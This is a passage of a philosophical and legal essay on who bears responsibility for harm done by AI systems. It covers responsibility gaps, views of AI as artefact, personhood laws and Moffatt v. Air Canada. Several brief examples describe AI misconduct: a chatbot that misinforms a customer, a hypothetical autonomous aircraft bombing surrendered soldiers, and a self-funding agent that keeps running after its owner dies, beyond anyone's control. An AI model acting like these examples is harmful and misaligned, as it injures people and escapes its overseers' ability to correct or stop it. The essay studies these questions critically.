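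There is less agreement about when ignorance is culpable. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival views. Volitionists blame people for their ignorance only if they were aware they ought to find out more. Attributionists blame them whenever the ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. If the loan officer knew the bank required a check and skipped it to leave early, both views would probably allow blame. If the officer had never thought about checking, a volitionist would excuse the officer, while an attributionist would ask whether the officer cared enough about applicants. Rudy thinks volitionists rely on too narrow an idea of control, and proposes an account based on a person's capacities.

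What people should have known also changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a programmer who released an experimental computer worm (a program that copies itself) and was surprised by how fast it spread. It was debatable whether the programmer had been negligent because worms were new then, but nobody would accept the same excuse today.

### Decisions for which no individual is responsible

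In the mortgage case, each of three people could have prevented the harm, but in other cases nobody could have prevented it alone. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count a person as responsible for a bad outcome only if that person could have prevented it whatever the others did. If nobody meets this condition, there is a responsibility gap. If several people meet it, responsibility is diffuse, which they also consider a fault because each person can blame the others.

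In one of their examples, a dance team consists of Ann, Bob and Charles, and the rules require a woman and a man to wear the same colour. The three choose their costumes separately and arrive in red, white and blue. The judges disqualify them, but none of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann had chosen last, knowing what the men were wearing, she could have matched one of them, and she alone would have been responsible for a failure.

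Changing the order in which people decide doesn't always help. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose that both refuse and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. Neither could have guaranteed clemency, because each needed the other's support. So by this definition neither is responsible, whichever decides first.

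Letting one person decide everything would avoid both gaps and diffusion of responsibility, and earlier work suggested that little else would. Naumov and Tao proved that a procedure in which everyone acts at the same time in each round, with full information, has no gaps only if one participant can at some point dictate the outcome either way. Jiang and Naumov found many less trivial procedures without gaps or diffusion when people act one after another.

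It is hard to tell which procedures these are. Jiang and Naumov proved that checking for gaps is Π₃-complete and checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete. Both problems are therefore at least as hard as NP-complete problems, for which most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists. This difficulty matters when a procedure has many participants, but with three people, one can write out every combination of choices.

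Whether anyone is responsible in the clemency case depends heavily on how responsibility is defined. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the board and the governor a degree of responsibility of 1/2 each, because either one's refusal would be decisive if the other changed its mind. An example from *Being implicated*, an article on guilt and indignation, also supports the view that someone can be to blame for a harm they could not have prevented alone. Three passers-by, unaware of each other, hear a man crying for help under a fallen beam, and all walk on because the site is dirty and the weather unpleasant. Two of them together could have moved the beam, but one alone could not. It seems right to be indignant with each of them over the man's death.

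Jiang and Naumov base their definition on the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. They attribute this principle to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, but his 1969 paper argued against it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains. In Frankfurt's example, Black is ready to make Jones perform an action if Jones shows any sign of not doing it. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones seems responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise, but critics dispute whether the example removes every alternative. Jiang and Naumov's definition also requires more than the principle does, because the clemency board could have done otherwise by supporting the prisoner but could not guarantee that the prisoner would live.

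In a companion paper, *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) look for someone who is responsible for the gap itself. Suppose the clemency board decides first and refuses to support the prisoner. Had it agreed, the governor would have had the final say and been responsible for any execution. By refusing, the board created a gap in which nobody was responsible, so Jiang and Naumov call the board second-order responsible for the execution. They prove that if each of *n* people acts once, in a fixed order and knowing all earlier choices, someone is always responsible at some order up to *n*.

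Real organisations rarely meet these conditions. For example, the loan officer may not have known that an engineer had disabled the check. But the idea still applies where the proof does not. Jiang and Naumov mention a conference paper that nobody reviewed. If the chair had assigned a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible; otherwise, the chair is second-order responsible. Likewise, if no one at the bank was assigned to check debts, the applicant could direct the complaint at the manager who should have assigned someone.

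## Why an AI system is treated as an artefact and not as a responsible agent

Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the vendor's model a degree of responsibility of 1 for the refused mortgage, the same as the loan officer, because the applicant would have got the loan if the model had scored the same record below 10%. Most writers nevertheless regard the model as an artefact, a thing people have made for a purpose, and expect the people around it to answer for the decision. They disagree about why, and only some of their reasons would still hold if a machine had real intentions.

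### Johnson's missing condition

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), starts from a standard philosophical account of action. Behaviour counts as an action, and so becomes open to moral judgement, if it meets five conditions:

1. An agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, one of which is an "intending to act".
2. The agent outwardly does something, such as moving its body.
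3. The internal state causes this behaviour and directs it rationally at something in the world.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson accepts that computers can meet the last four conditions. In the mortgage case, the system puts out a score that leads to a refusal, its internal calculations cause that output, and the applicant suffers as a result. But she argues that computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states. Even if someone insisted on calling their internal states mental, she adds, none would be an intending to act, because that arises from an agent's freedom.

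Johnson gives the example of two men who both believe a woman is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and see a gun within reach. One picks it up and shoots, and the other doesn't. Since their beliefs and desires are the same, the difference must lie in the intention to act, which the first man formed by choosing to shoot. Johnson admits that this freedom to choose is somewhat mysterious, but she thinks morality makes no sense without it.

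Johnson argues that responsibility requires action, that action requires an intending that comes from freedom, and that computers have no such intending. One reply is that some programs are not fully predictable, and that neural networks learn to behave in ways their programmers don't understand. Johnson answers that unpredictability may be nothing like human freedom, and that we have no way of knowing whether the two are alike in the respect that matters. This is a fair answer to someone who claims that machines are free, but it does not support her conclusion that computers "can never be" moral agents, because if we can't know whether the two are alike, we can't rule out that they are.

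In the rest of her paper, Johnson argues that machines still matter morally. Unlike a stone, an artefact has a designer, who set it up to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. A user then puts it to work. Johnson therefore thinks that designer, artefact and user act together, and that we should evaluate all three.

Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designers nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it would explode under any weight. She then imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them, and learns which methods work best, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it operates. Johnson thinks the learning makes no essential difference. In her view, the designer and the user are taking a risk with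 consequences they may not foresee, and they ought to be careful.

In her view, we can criticise the model in the mortgage case without blaming it. The vendor built it to treat every recorded debt as certain, however poor the record, and the bank chose to use it.

### Bryson's argument from choice

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson reached a similar conclusion in 2018 by another route. She calls something a moral agent if a society holds it responsible for its actions, and a moral patient if a society considers itself responsible for its well-being. Both definitions refer to what a society does, so no discovery about machines could settle whether a machine is either. Her argument goes roughly like this:

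1. People make both AI systems and moral systems, and can change both, so a machine's moral status is something they choose.
2. A good choice keeps the moral system coherent and disturbs existing norms as little as possible.
3. Giving machines responsibility would let the people who sell and operate them avoid it, and building machines that could suffer or compete with us would be bad for them and for us.
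4. The benefits would be small.
5. So people should not build machines that qualify as moral agents or patients. Responsibility should stay with the owner or operator, or with the manufacturer if the machine malfunctions.

Bryson grants that a machine can take a moral action, in the sense that it can recognise which option a society prefers and act on it, as a well-trained dog can. A small child may know that they could have behaved better, but the adults in charge are still legally responsible.

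She finds one opposing argument persuasive. Holding a very complex system responsible might some day be the simplest way to control it, and this might be worth the loss of human responsibility. She replies that nobody has yet shown that this is needed.

The argument is weaker where it assumes that developers have enough control over what they build. Bryson thinks we can avoid building machines that suffer because we have avoided it so far. But developers train today's systems rather than specifying them part by part. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites a remark by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that such systems are "grown" more than built. A developer who can't predict what training will produce will find it hard to follow the advice not to build a certain kind of machine, and the advice doesn't help much once somebody has built one.

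### Dignum's tools and List's corporations

Dignum argues in her 2019 book that AI systems are artefacts and that an artefact cannot be a responsible actor, so responsibility must lie with people. She adds that AI systems operate on behalf of people and corporations, both of which already have legal personhood, and she considers this enough to deal with legal questions about what the systems do.

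The claim that artefacts can't be responsible actors is hard to accept as it stands. People also create corporations deliberately and for a purpose, and we routinely hold corporations responsible. Dignum's own legal step relies on this. The philosopher Christian List directly compares AI systems with corporations. If a company can pursue aims, make decisions and answer for them without having a mind, being an artefact can't by itself disqualify a machine.

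But a company, unlike the credit model, is made up of people who can respond to a court's judgment. Gervais and Nay describe how courts convict companies of crimes that require intent. A court may add together what several employees knew, or treat one employee's state of mind as the company's, so the intentions it finds in a company come from people. *Law at the Speed of AI* likewise stresses that a company's legal responsibility remains tied to identifiable humans, who face the consequences if it breaks the law. If a court fines the bank, its owners lose money and its managers have a reason to change how they lend.

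Dignum could repair her premise by saying that an artefact is a responsible actor only if it includes people who can respond to reasons. That would include banks and exclude credit models. But it would raise the question of whether an artefact that could respond to reasons without any people in it would also be responsible, and calling it an artefact would not settle that.

### Correction without blame

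Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders took a middle position in 2004. They held that a system can be a source of moral harm, and that people can correct it for that reason, although it deserves no blame. Whether to call it an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which features we look at. The credit model looks like a mechanism to someone reading its weights, but someone watching it sort thousands of applicants might reasonably describe it as an agent that harms some of them.

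Johnson objects that a level of abstraction is no use here if it separates a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it. She could still agree with Floridi and Sanders on many practical steps, such as withdrawing a harmful model. They differ over whether calling the model an agent draws attention away from the people responsible. It might in the mortgage case, because correcting the model would leave the false debt on the record and the officer still approving refusals without reading them.

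Cranefield and Oren's proposal for software that gives and demands accounts shows how correction without blame could work. They imagine a relief operation after an earthquake, with robots from several countries and a human operator in charge. A supply robot makes way for one rescuing casualties. On its new route it meets an obstacle missing from its map and arrives hours late, by which time the wounded are in much worse condition. The operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. The robot answers that its rules allow this only if its map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots and sends a drone with the urgent supplies.

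The exchange has the three phases of an account, including a remedy, and the robot's answers make the bad rule easy to find. But a person asks the questions, judges the answers and changes the rule. Later in the story, several mapping drones stop working because the operator postponed their maintenance without consulting a technician, and a supervisor calls the operator to account for it.

Cranefield and Oren also expect a rational software agent to put more effort into goals for which it could face a sanction. This would make accountability useful even between machines. But the threat of a sanction works only if a designer has made the agent treat sanctions as something to avoid, so it is closer to engineering than to punishment.

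### Do capable agents have intentions?

The learning worm was the most advanced system in Johnson's paper. Gervais and Nay tested a modern AI agent for the features of behaviour from which courts infer a person's intentions. They asked it to build a small web server with a login system while they introduced four kinds of failure: missing software components, file permission errors, network port clashes and corrupted settings. In fifty trials the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it rarely just repeated a failed command. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure occurred together, apparently because it then dropped its whole approach and tried another, such as a different programming language.

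If a person kept going like this, a court would take the persistence as evidence of purpose. Gervais and Nay don't claim that the agent wanted anything, and say that their argument doesn't depend on any view about machine consciousness. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind would go further, because they define a mental state by the role it plays in a system, whether the system is made of brain cells or computer chips. If some state inside the agent represents a goal, shapes its plans and keeps guiding it after setbacks, a functionalist has good reason to call that state an intention.

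But the experiment also fits Johnson's view, because the agent never changed the goal the experimenters gave it. Johnson's two men differed over whether to act at all, whereas nothing in this task gave the agent a reason to refuse. An agent that works around every obstacle to follow its instructions is a much more capable version of her worm. Testing whether an agent ever sets aside its instructions for reasons of its own would take a different experiment, and even then people would argue about where those reasons came from.

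Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, defends a conclusion like Johnson's without her mysterious freedom. On this account free will doesn't require unpredictability. It requires acting for reasons and treating one's actions as one's own. The argument has four steps:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to something can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent, and it must be able to recognise its actions as its own.
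3. An agent of this kind has the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Large language models, the systems behind most current AI agents, lack both capacities, so they can't be responsible.

Keshet illustrates the second step with a thermometer that displays 22°C. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning but not mistaken, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's text. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and a sampling procedure selects one, often with some randomness. This randomness does not amount to choice, and Keshet argues that reasoning models that generate several solutions and select the most consistent one are not deliberating.

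The point about randomness seems right, and it rules out the idea that a machine is free because its output varies. The fourth step is much more contested. Describing a brain as cells passing signals also leaves out beliefs and commitments, but we don't conclude from this that people have none. Some of Keshet's technical description is also too narrow. It describes models as learning only to predict human text, with no sampling during training, but developers now also train reasoning models by rewarding good answers that the models generate. This makes it harder to dismiss a model as a device that only continues other people's sentences, though it doesn't prove that the model means what it writes.

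Capable agents weaken Johnson's argument that computer systems can never be responsible agents because they lack intentions. In 2006 it was easy to say that programs had nothing resembling an intention. Some now behave as if they had intentions, and whether they do depends on a dispute about the mind that behavioural tests alone can't settle. Her claim about designers and users is less affected. A manager who sends an employee to break into a rival's office is not excused because the employee had intentions too. Similarly, the people who built and deployed an agent could remain responsible for what it did even if it had intentions.

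Bryson's argument doesn't depend on AI systems lacking intentions. She quotes Johnson on freedom with approval, but then defines freedom as a capacity for choice that society recognises. Her argument requires that the disadvantages of holding an agent responsible outweigh the benefits, which could be true even if the agent had intentions. The law is the clearest place to look for these disadvantages and benefits.

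### Legal personhood

A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights or bear duties. Companies are legal persons, though they feel nothing, so a machine could in principle become one without being a moral agent. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that AI is currently property, with no rights or duties, and so cannot be liable.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of reason for making an AI system a legal person. One is convenience, since people could then sue the system or sign contracts with it. The other is that the system might deserve recognition for its own sake. Arguments about accountability mostly concern convenience.

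In February 2017 the European Parliament recommended that the European Commission consider a special legal status for robots in the long run, so that at least the most sophisticated could become "electronic persons". The attraction is that a victim would always have a defendant, even if nobody could work out which human had caused the harm. Dignum dismissed such suggestions as closer to science fiction than to scientific truth.

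Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published a more practical objection the same year, arguing that electronic personhood would shield the makers. A company could transfer its liabilities to an artificial person with hardly any assets, and if that person went bankrupt, nobody would have a reason to behave differently. Suppose the vendor registered its credit model as an electronic person with €1,000 in the bank. An applicant who won €20,000 in damages from the model would collect only €1,000, and the vendor could go on selling copies.

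If a legislator required the model to carry insurance, a person or company would have to pay for it, so it isn't clear what the model's personhood would add. Gervais and Nay recommend compulsory insurance or compensation funds without changing the machine's status.

*Law at the Speed of AI* raises the related problem that nobody can jail an AI system or rely on its feelings to make a penalty work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form called the "A-corp" for identifying AI agents, offers a partial answer. It treats agents as having goals only in the sense that their behaviour tends to bring about certain results. A penalty might then influence an agent by obstructing its goal, even if the agent feels nothing. Taking money from an agent could work if it needs money to keep running, but would not change the scores that the vendor's credit model produces.

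### The chatbot and the defence of autonomy

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the site, where the airline's policy ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, and the airline refused the discount.

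In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission. He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

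The description of Air Canada's chatbot as a separate legal entity is Rivers's summary of the airline's argument, though people often attribute the words to the airline itself. As he reports it, the argument also covered human employees, so it was hardly a theory about AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* reads the decision as a direct refusal to treat an AI system as separate from the company. That is a fair account of the outcome, but the airline gave no reasons for its position, so Rivers had little to refute and needed only the ordinary rule that a business must take reasonable care not to mislead its customers.

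California has since made a similar point in a statute. In October 2025 the governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which came into force on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system alleged to have caused harm. They may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still present evidence about causation or foreseeability.

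The law rules out one defence but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. If the mortgage case arose in California, neither the vendor nor the bank could argue that the model had arrived at 11.5% on its own. The vendor could still argue that the model worked as intended and that the false debt led to the refusal. A court would then have to decide which firm should pay.

### Laws against AI personhood

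Other US states have addressed personhood directly. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), by Tony Rost, lists laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), and bills in several other states. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy.

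The bills' sponsors have had various concerns. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), which announced the Tennessee bill, mentions companies that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives and candidates who had tried to run chatbots for public office. The Oklahoma sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports the same fear among other lawmakers and legal experts. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. The bill does not seem to have become law, since High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described the state in June as having almost no AI rules apart from a new one for schools.

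Some of these laws are only partly about AI. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids governmental entities to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, and also for bodies of water, weather, plants and nonhuman animals. In Washington State, a legislator introduced a similar bill three months after voters in the city of Everett had given a river legal rights.

Rost objects that none of the laws expires or provides for a scientific review. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25–30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. He would let the laws stand but require legislators to renew them after, say, ten years. His claim that the laws close the question permanently goes too far, since a legislature can repeal them. His objection also applies better to a bill like Missouri's, which would declare AI systems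 "non-sentient" for all purposes of state law, than to Utah's section, which doesn't mention consciousness.

These laws also rule out the AI system as a defendant without identifying whom a person harmed by it can sue instead. The California statute is more useful to a claimant, although it doesn't deal with personhood. The bans may also be easy to get around. Gervais and Nay point out that in several US states an AI system can lawfully operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company is the legal person in that arrangement, so a ban on recognising AI as a person might not affect it.

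### Dividing up personhood

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, rejects the choice between full personhood and none. It describes personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community attaches to something it can identify. The community can assign these separately. For example, it could make an AI agent subject to sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

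Maritime law provides a model for holding an object liable. A court can arrest a ship and, if the owners don't appear, sell it to pay a claim. Nobody believes that the ship has a mind. The rule exists because ships can do enormous damage while their owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017, mainly has rights rather than liabilities. Local Māori regard the river as an ancestor, and the law reflects duties that people owe to it.

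Leibo and colleagues consider an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner has died, and then harms someone. A court could seize the agent's funds or "arrest" its software, provided the agent had a registered identity through which the court could find it.

This proposal is more careful than the European Parliament's, but the objection about shielding the makers still partly applies. A ship is valuable and can't be copied, so seizing it compensates the victim and hurts the owner. An agent may have spent its money, and someone could copy its software before the court acted. If the agent has an owner, making the agent itself liable could protect the owner, unless the law kept the owner liable too. The proposal is most convincing when there is nobody else to sue.

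A law article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) gives a less hopeful view of that situation. It divides agents into those that one firm builds and deploys, those with a separate but known developer and deployer, and those with no identifiable developer or deployer. It tests five doctrines of liability, including negligence and product liability, and finds that all five fail for the last group because there is nobody to hold responsible. According to the article, legal personhood alone would probably not fix this.

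Gervais and Nay focus on the ordinary case, in which the people behind the system are known. They separate three questions that arguments about AI personhood tend to mix up. Status is about whether the system is a person with rights. Attribution is about whose conduct and intentions the system's behaviour counts as in law. Governance covers practical arrangements such as regulation and insurance. Courts can decide attribution without deciding status.

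The law already holds people responsible for actions they did not perform themselves. Employers are liable for much of what their employees do at work. American statutes recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" without a human watching, and the necessary intention comes from a person's decision to use the software for that purpose. Courts can also enforce a contract without knowing what a party privately intended. In the 1954 case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller said he had been joking, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious.

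A court might treat an AI agent's behaviour as intentional for the purpose of compensation and hold the deployer responsible for it. Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider how independently the system acted, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where it was used. They would set a lower threshold in finance, healthcare and education. They also suggest that a court could draw conclusions against a defendant who controlled a system but can't explain what it did.

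Gervais and Nay consider the objection that this amounts to personhood. They reply that such a finding applies only to the legal question at hand, gives the machine no rights, and leaves a human or a company responsible. They compare it to the law on animals, under which keepers must pay for harm done by dangerous animals and courts need not decide what the animal intended. The case against the people behind an AI system is stronger in one way, because people design AI systems but not animals.

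In the mortgage case, attribution would make the refusal the bank's own act. The applicant could then bring a claim against an organisation that has money and can reconsider the loan, and a claim against the model would seem to add nothing. In the case of the agent that has outlived its owner, there is nobody to whom its acts can be attributed. Registering an operator for every agent would help only if somebody had to take over the agent or switch it off when the operator died.

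## Whether learning machines leave harms for which nobody is responsible

If an AI agent keeps running after its owner is gone, there is nobody to sue. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can create a similar problem even when their makers and operators are alive and easy to find, because neither has enough control over such a machine to deserve blame for what it does.

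Matthias begins with the usual way of dividing responsibility for a machine. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

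No manual can describe everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The system had changed its own settings while in use, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. Because the system learns by trial and error, it has to make some mistakes to work.

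The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns while in use takes this control away from both its maker and its operator.
3. So neither of them is responsible for the harm it causes.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is.

Matthias says little about whether the machine itself could be responsible, but Robert Sparrow took up that question in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who built the weapon to choose for itself, or the commanding officer, who did not choose this target. He also thinks punishing the aircraft would make no sense, because it cannot suffer.

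Matthias thought modern societies could not do without learning machines, so morality and law would have to adapt. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

### Foreseeing the harm and choosing the risk

The argument works only if responsibility requires foreseeing a harm in detail. A driver who speeds through a village at night doesn't know whether they will hit anyone, or whom, but we blame them if they do. Courts often take the same view. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held that burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, and that this was enough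 for liability.

One of Matthias's examples fits this pattern. A program diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist, and its designers have set it to risk false alarms rather than miss a tumour. They know it will tell some healthy people they have cancer, but not which people. Matthias concludes that the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. It seems more accurate to say that the programmer has a good justification, because a missed cancer is usually worse. Like Duff's driver who swerved to avoid a child, the programmer would still have to answer for the choice.

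Matthias replies in a footnote that statistics cannot guarantee against a particular error, and so do not help settle who is responsible. But the bank in the mortgage case also knows only that most people just over its limit would have repaid, not which ones. It would be strange if this ignorance freed the bank from having to defend the limit.

The second premise overlooks the decision to put the machine into use. Hart's sea captain may have been too drunk to steer when his ship sank, but he had control when he started drinking. Similarly, a manufacturer that can't control what a lift learns can still decide whether to sell it, what limits to build in and how closely to watch it. Matthias grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point.

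Matthias also suggests that no safer system may have been available, because fixed programs can't handle tasks such as traffic control or exploring other planets. That is a reason to take the risk, but it doesn't show that nobody chose to take it. If the reason is good and the makers were careful, the harm is an accident. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible when a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, and that society bears the loss. If the reason is bad, somebody made a poor decision and may deserve blame. Neither case involves a harm for which someone ought to be to blame but nobody is.

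This reply works less well when many people share the decision. A vendor and a bank might each reasonably expect the other to test a model on the bank's customers. If neither tests it, each has an excuse, but together they have taken a risk that neither would defend. This problem of many hands existed long before learning machines, but a system that nobody fully understands makes it easier for each party to assume that another has checked.

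### Four gaps, and several ways to deny or fill them

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four responsibility gaps, each with its own causes.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone takes reasonable care, and a wrongful refusal still gets through |
| Moral accountability | Someone involved who can explain their part to the people affected | A loan officer can't tell an applicant why the score was so high |
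| Public accountability | An organisation or official able to explain itself to a public forum | The bank can't explain the model to its supervisor because the vendor keeps the details secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job and are able to do it | Nobody thinks that checking the supplier's records is part of their work |

The mortgage case has no culpability gap, because the officer skipped the check. When Dutch officials could not see what had produced a parent's risk score, this left gaps in moral and public accountability, and finding someone to blame would not have closed either gap.

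Compensation does not fill these gaps either. Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as ways to spread the cost of accidents, but an insurance payout, like a confidential settlement, would not give the refused applicant an explanation. The philosopher John Danaher adds that people who suffer harm often want to see someone punished. He calls the lack of a suitable person to punish a "retribution gap", and one danger is that the public will pick a scapegoat.

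Peter Königs (2022) is less worried. He asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to say more precisely when they occur, and argues that even if they do, neither their likely consequences nor the rules of war give much reason for concern. His argument is fairly convincing for blame, because a company that has to pay for every harm its machines cause has a reason to prevent harm, whether or not anyone there deserves blame. It is less convincing for gaps in accountability, since an applicant who can't get an explanation can't show that the record is wrong.

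Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible set of practices, so when we can't blame a person, we may still demand answers or change how the machine behaves. Someone who believes in a culpability gap could accept all of this and still say that nobody deserves blame for the harm. Tigard's argument works best against the claim that we have no way to respond to such harms.

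Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) also deny that there is a responsibility gap, but for a reason closer to the one about accidents and poor decisions. They argue that some harms are nobody's fault and that we can indirectly blame designers, manufacturers or regulators for the rest. They think the real problem is a "control gap", which exists when a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable. A regulator could check a lending model for a control gap before anyone gets hurt by asking how many good borrowers it would turn away and whether that number is tolerable.

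Maximilian Kiener and Trystan Goetze both argued in 2022 that people can take responsibility for harm that isn't their fault. Kiener compares taking responsibility to giving consent. A person can permit something by saying so, and can similarly make themselves answerable for harm done by an AI system, even after it has happened. He rejects the stronger idea that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever a weapon does. Goetze thinks the designers of a system *ought* to take responsibility, because its actions are closely connected with their own work. He calls this connection moral entanglement. Parents do something similar when they apologise and pay for a window their child has broken.

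Both proposals depend on somebody stepping forward, and they still need a forum that can hold that person or company to its word.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to address all four gaps by designing systems, and the organisations around them, for "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it precisely in 2018, with two conditions.

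The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. We can test this by asking what the system would do if the facts were different. The bank refuses people because they may not repay, and the applicant's true debt matters to that reason. But the system tracked the recorded debt, so it would have given the same answer whether that debt belonged to the applicant or to a stranger.

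The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect people. This person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A loan officer who presses "approve" without knowing how the model treats doubtful records would not qualify.

By this standard, a system may be under control without anyone watching it, and having a person approve every decision does not guarantee control. However, the tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count, so a credit model could perfectly track a bank's wish to avoid losses and still treat applicants unfairly.

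### A proof that responsibility cannot be divided

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that no design can save individual responsibility once AI agents become autonomous enough. They set four axioms for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

- **Attributability:** only those who causally affected the outcome get a share.
- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome, knowing what they knew and what they were about to do.
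- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share is above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI agents influence each other. In one example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment recommender, a doctor reviews the recommendation, and the doctor's updates go back to the diagnostic model. Each AI agent gets an autonomy score from 0 to 1, which is the degree to which it acts on its own policy multiplied by the degree to which its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. The lowest score in the loop is *a*, and the total number of people and AI agents in the loop is *n*.

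Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that for some outcomes, which only the loop's members can affect, no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the foreseeability bound, no share can then exceed 1 − *a*, so all the shares together come to at most *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if

*a* > 1 − 1/*n*.

With three members, the threshold is about 0.67. At a score of 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3, which leaves at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. The contradiction does not depend on the non-vacuity axiom. Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 random groups, but they acknowledge that the simulations test the model's consistency, not how well it describes real systems.

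A critic can reject completeness, as Chockler and Halpern in effect do, since their degrees of responsibility for the mortgage refusal added up to 3. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the legal rule that each of several wrongdoers can owe full compensation for a harm they caused together. That rule ensures the victim gets paid, but it lets each person's liability reach the full amount instead of dividing that amount into shares.

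The foreseeability bound is also doubtful. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, and fires at a stranger, who dies. The chance of this was one in six, so the bound limits the man's share of the responsibility to 1/6. Nobody else caused the death, so 5/6 of the responsibility is left over, although the case involves no AI and no loop. The axioms therefore conflict in a case of ordinary recklessness, and Tibebu and Shemtaga are wrong to say that responsibility can always be divided when there is no loop.

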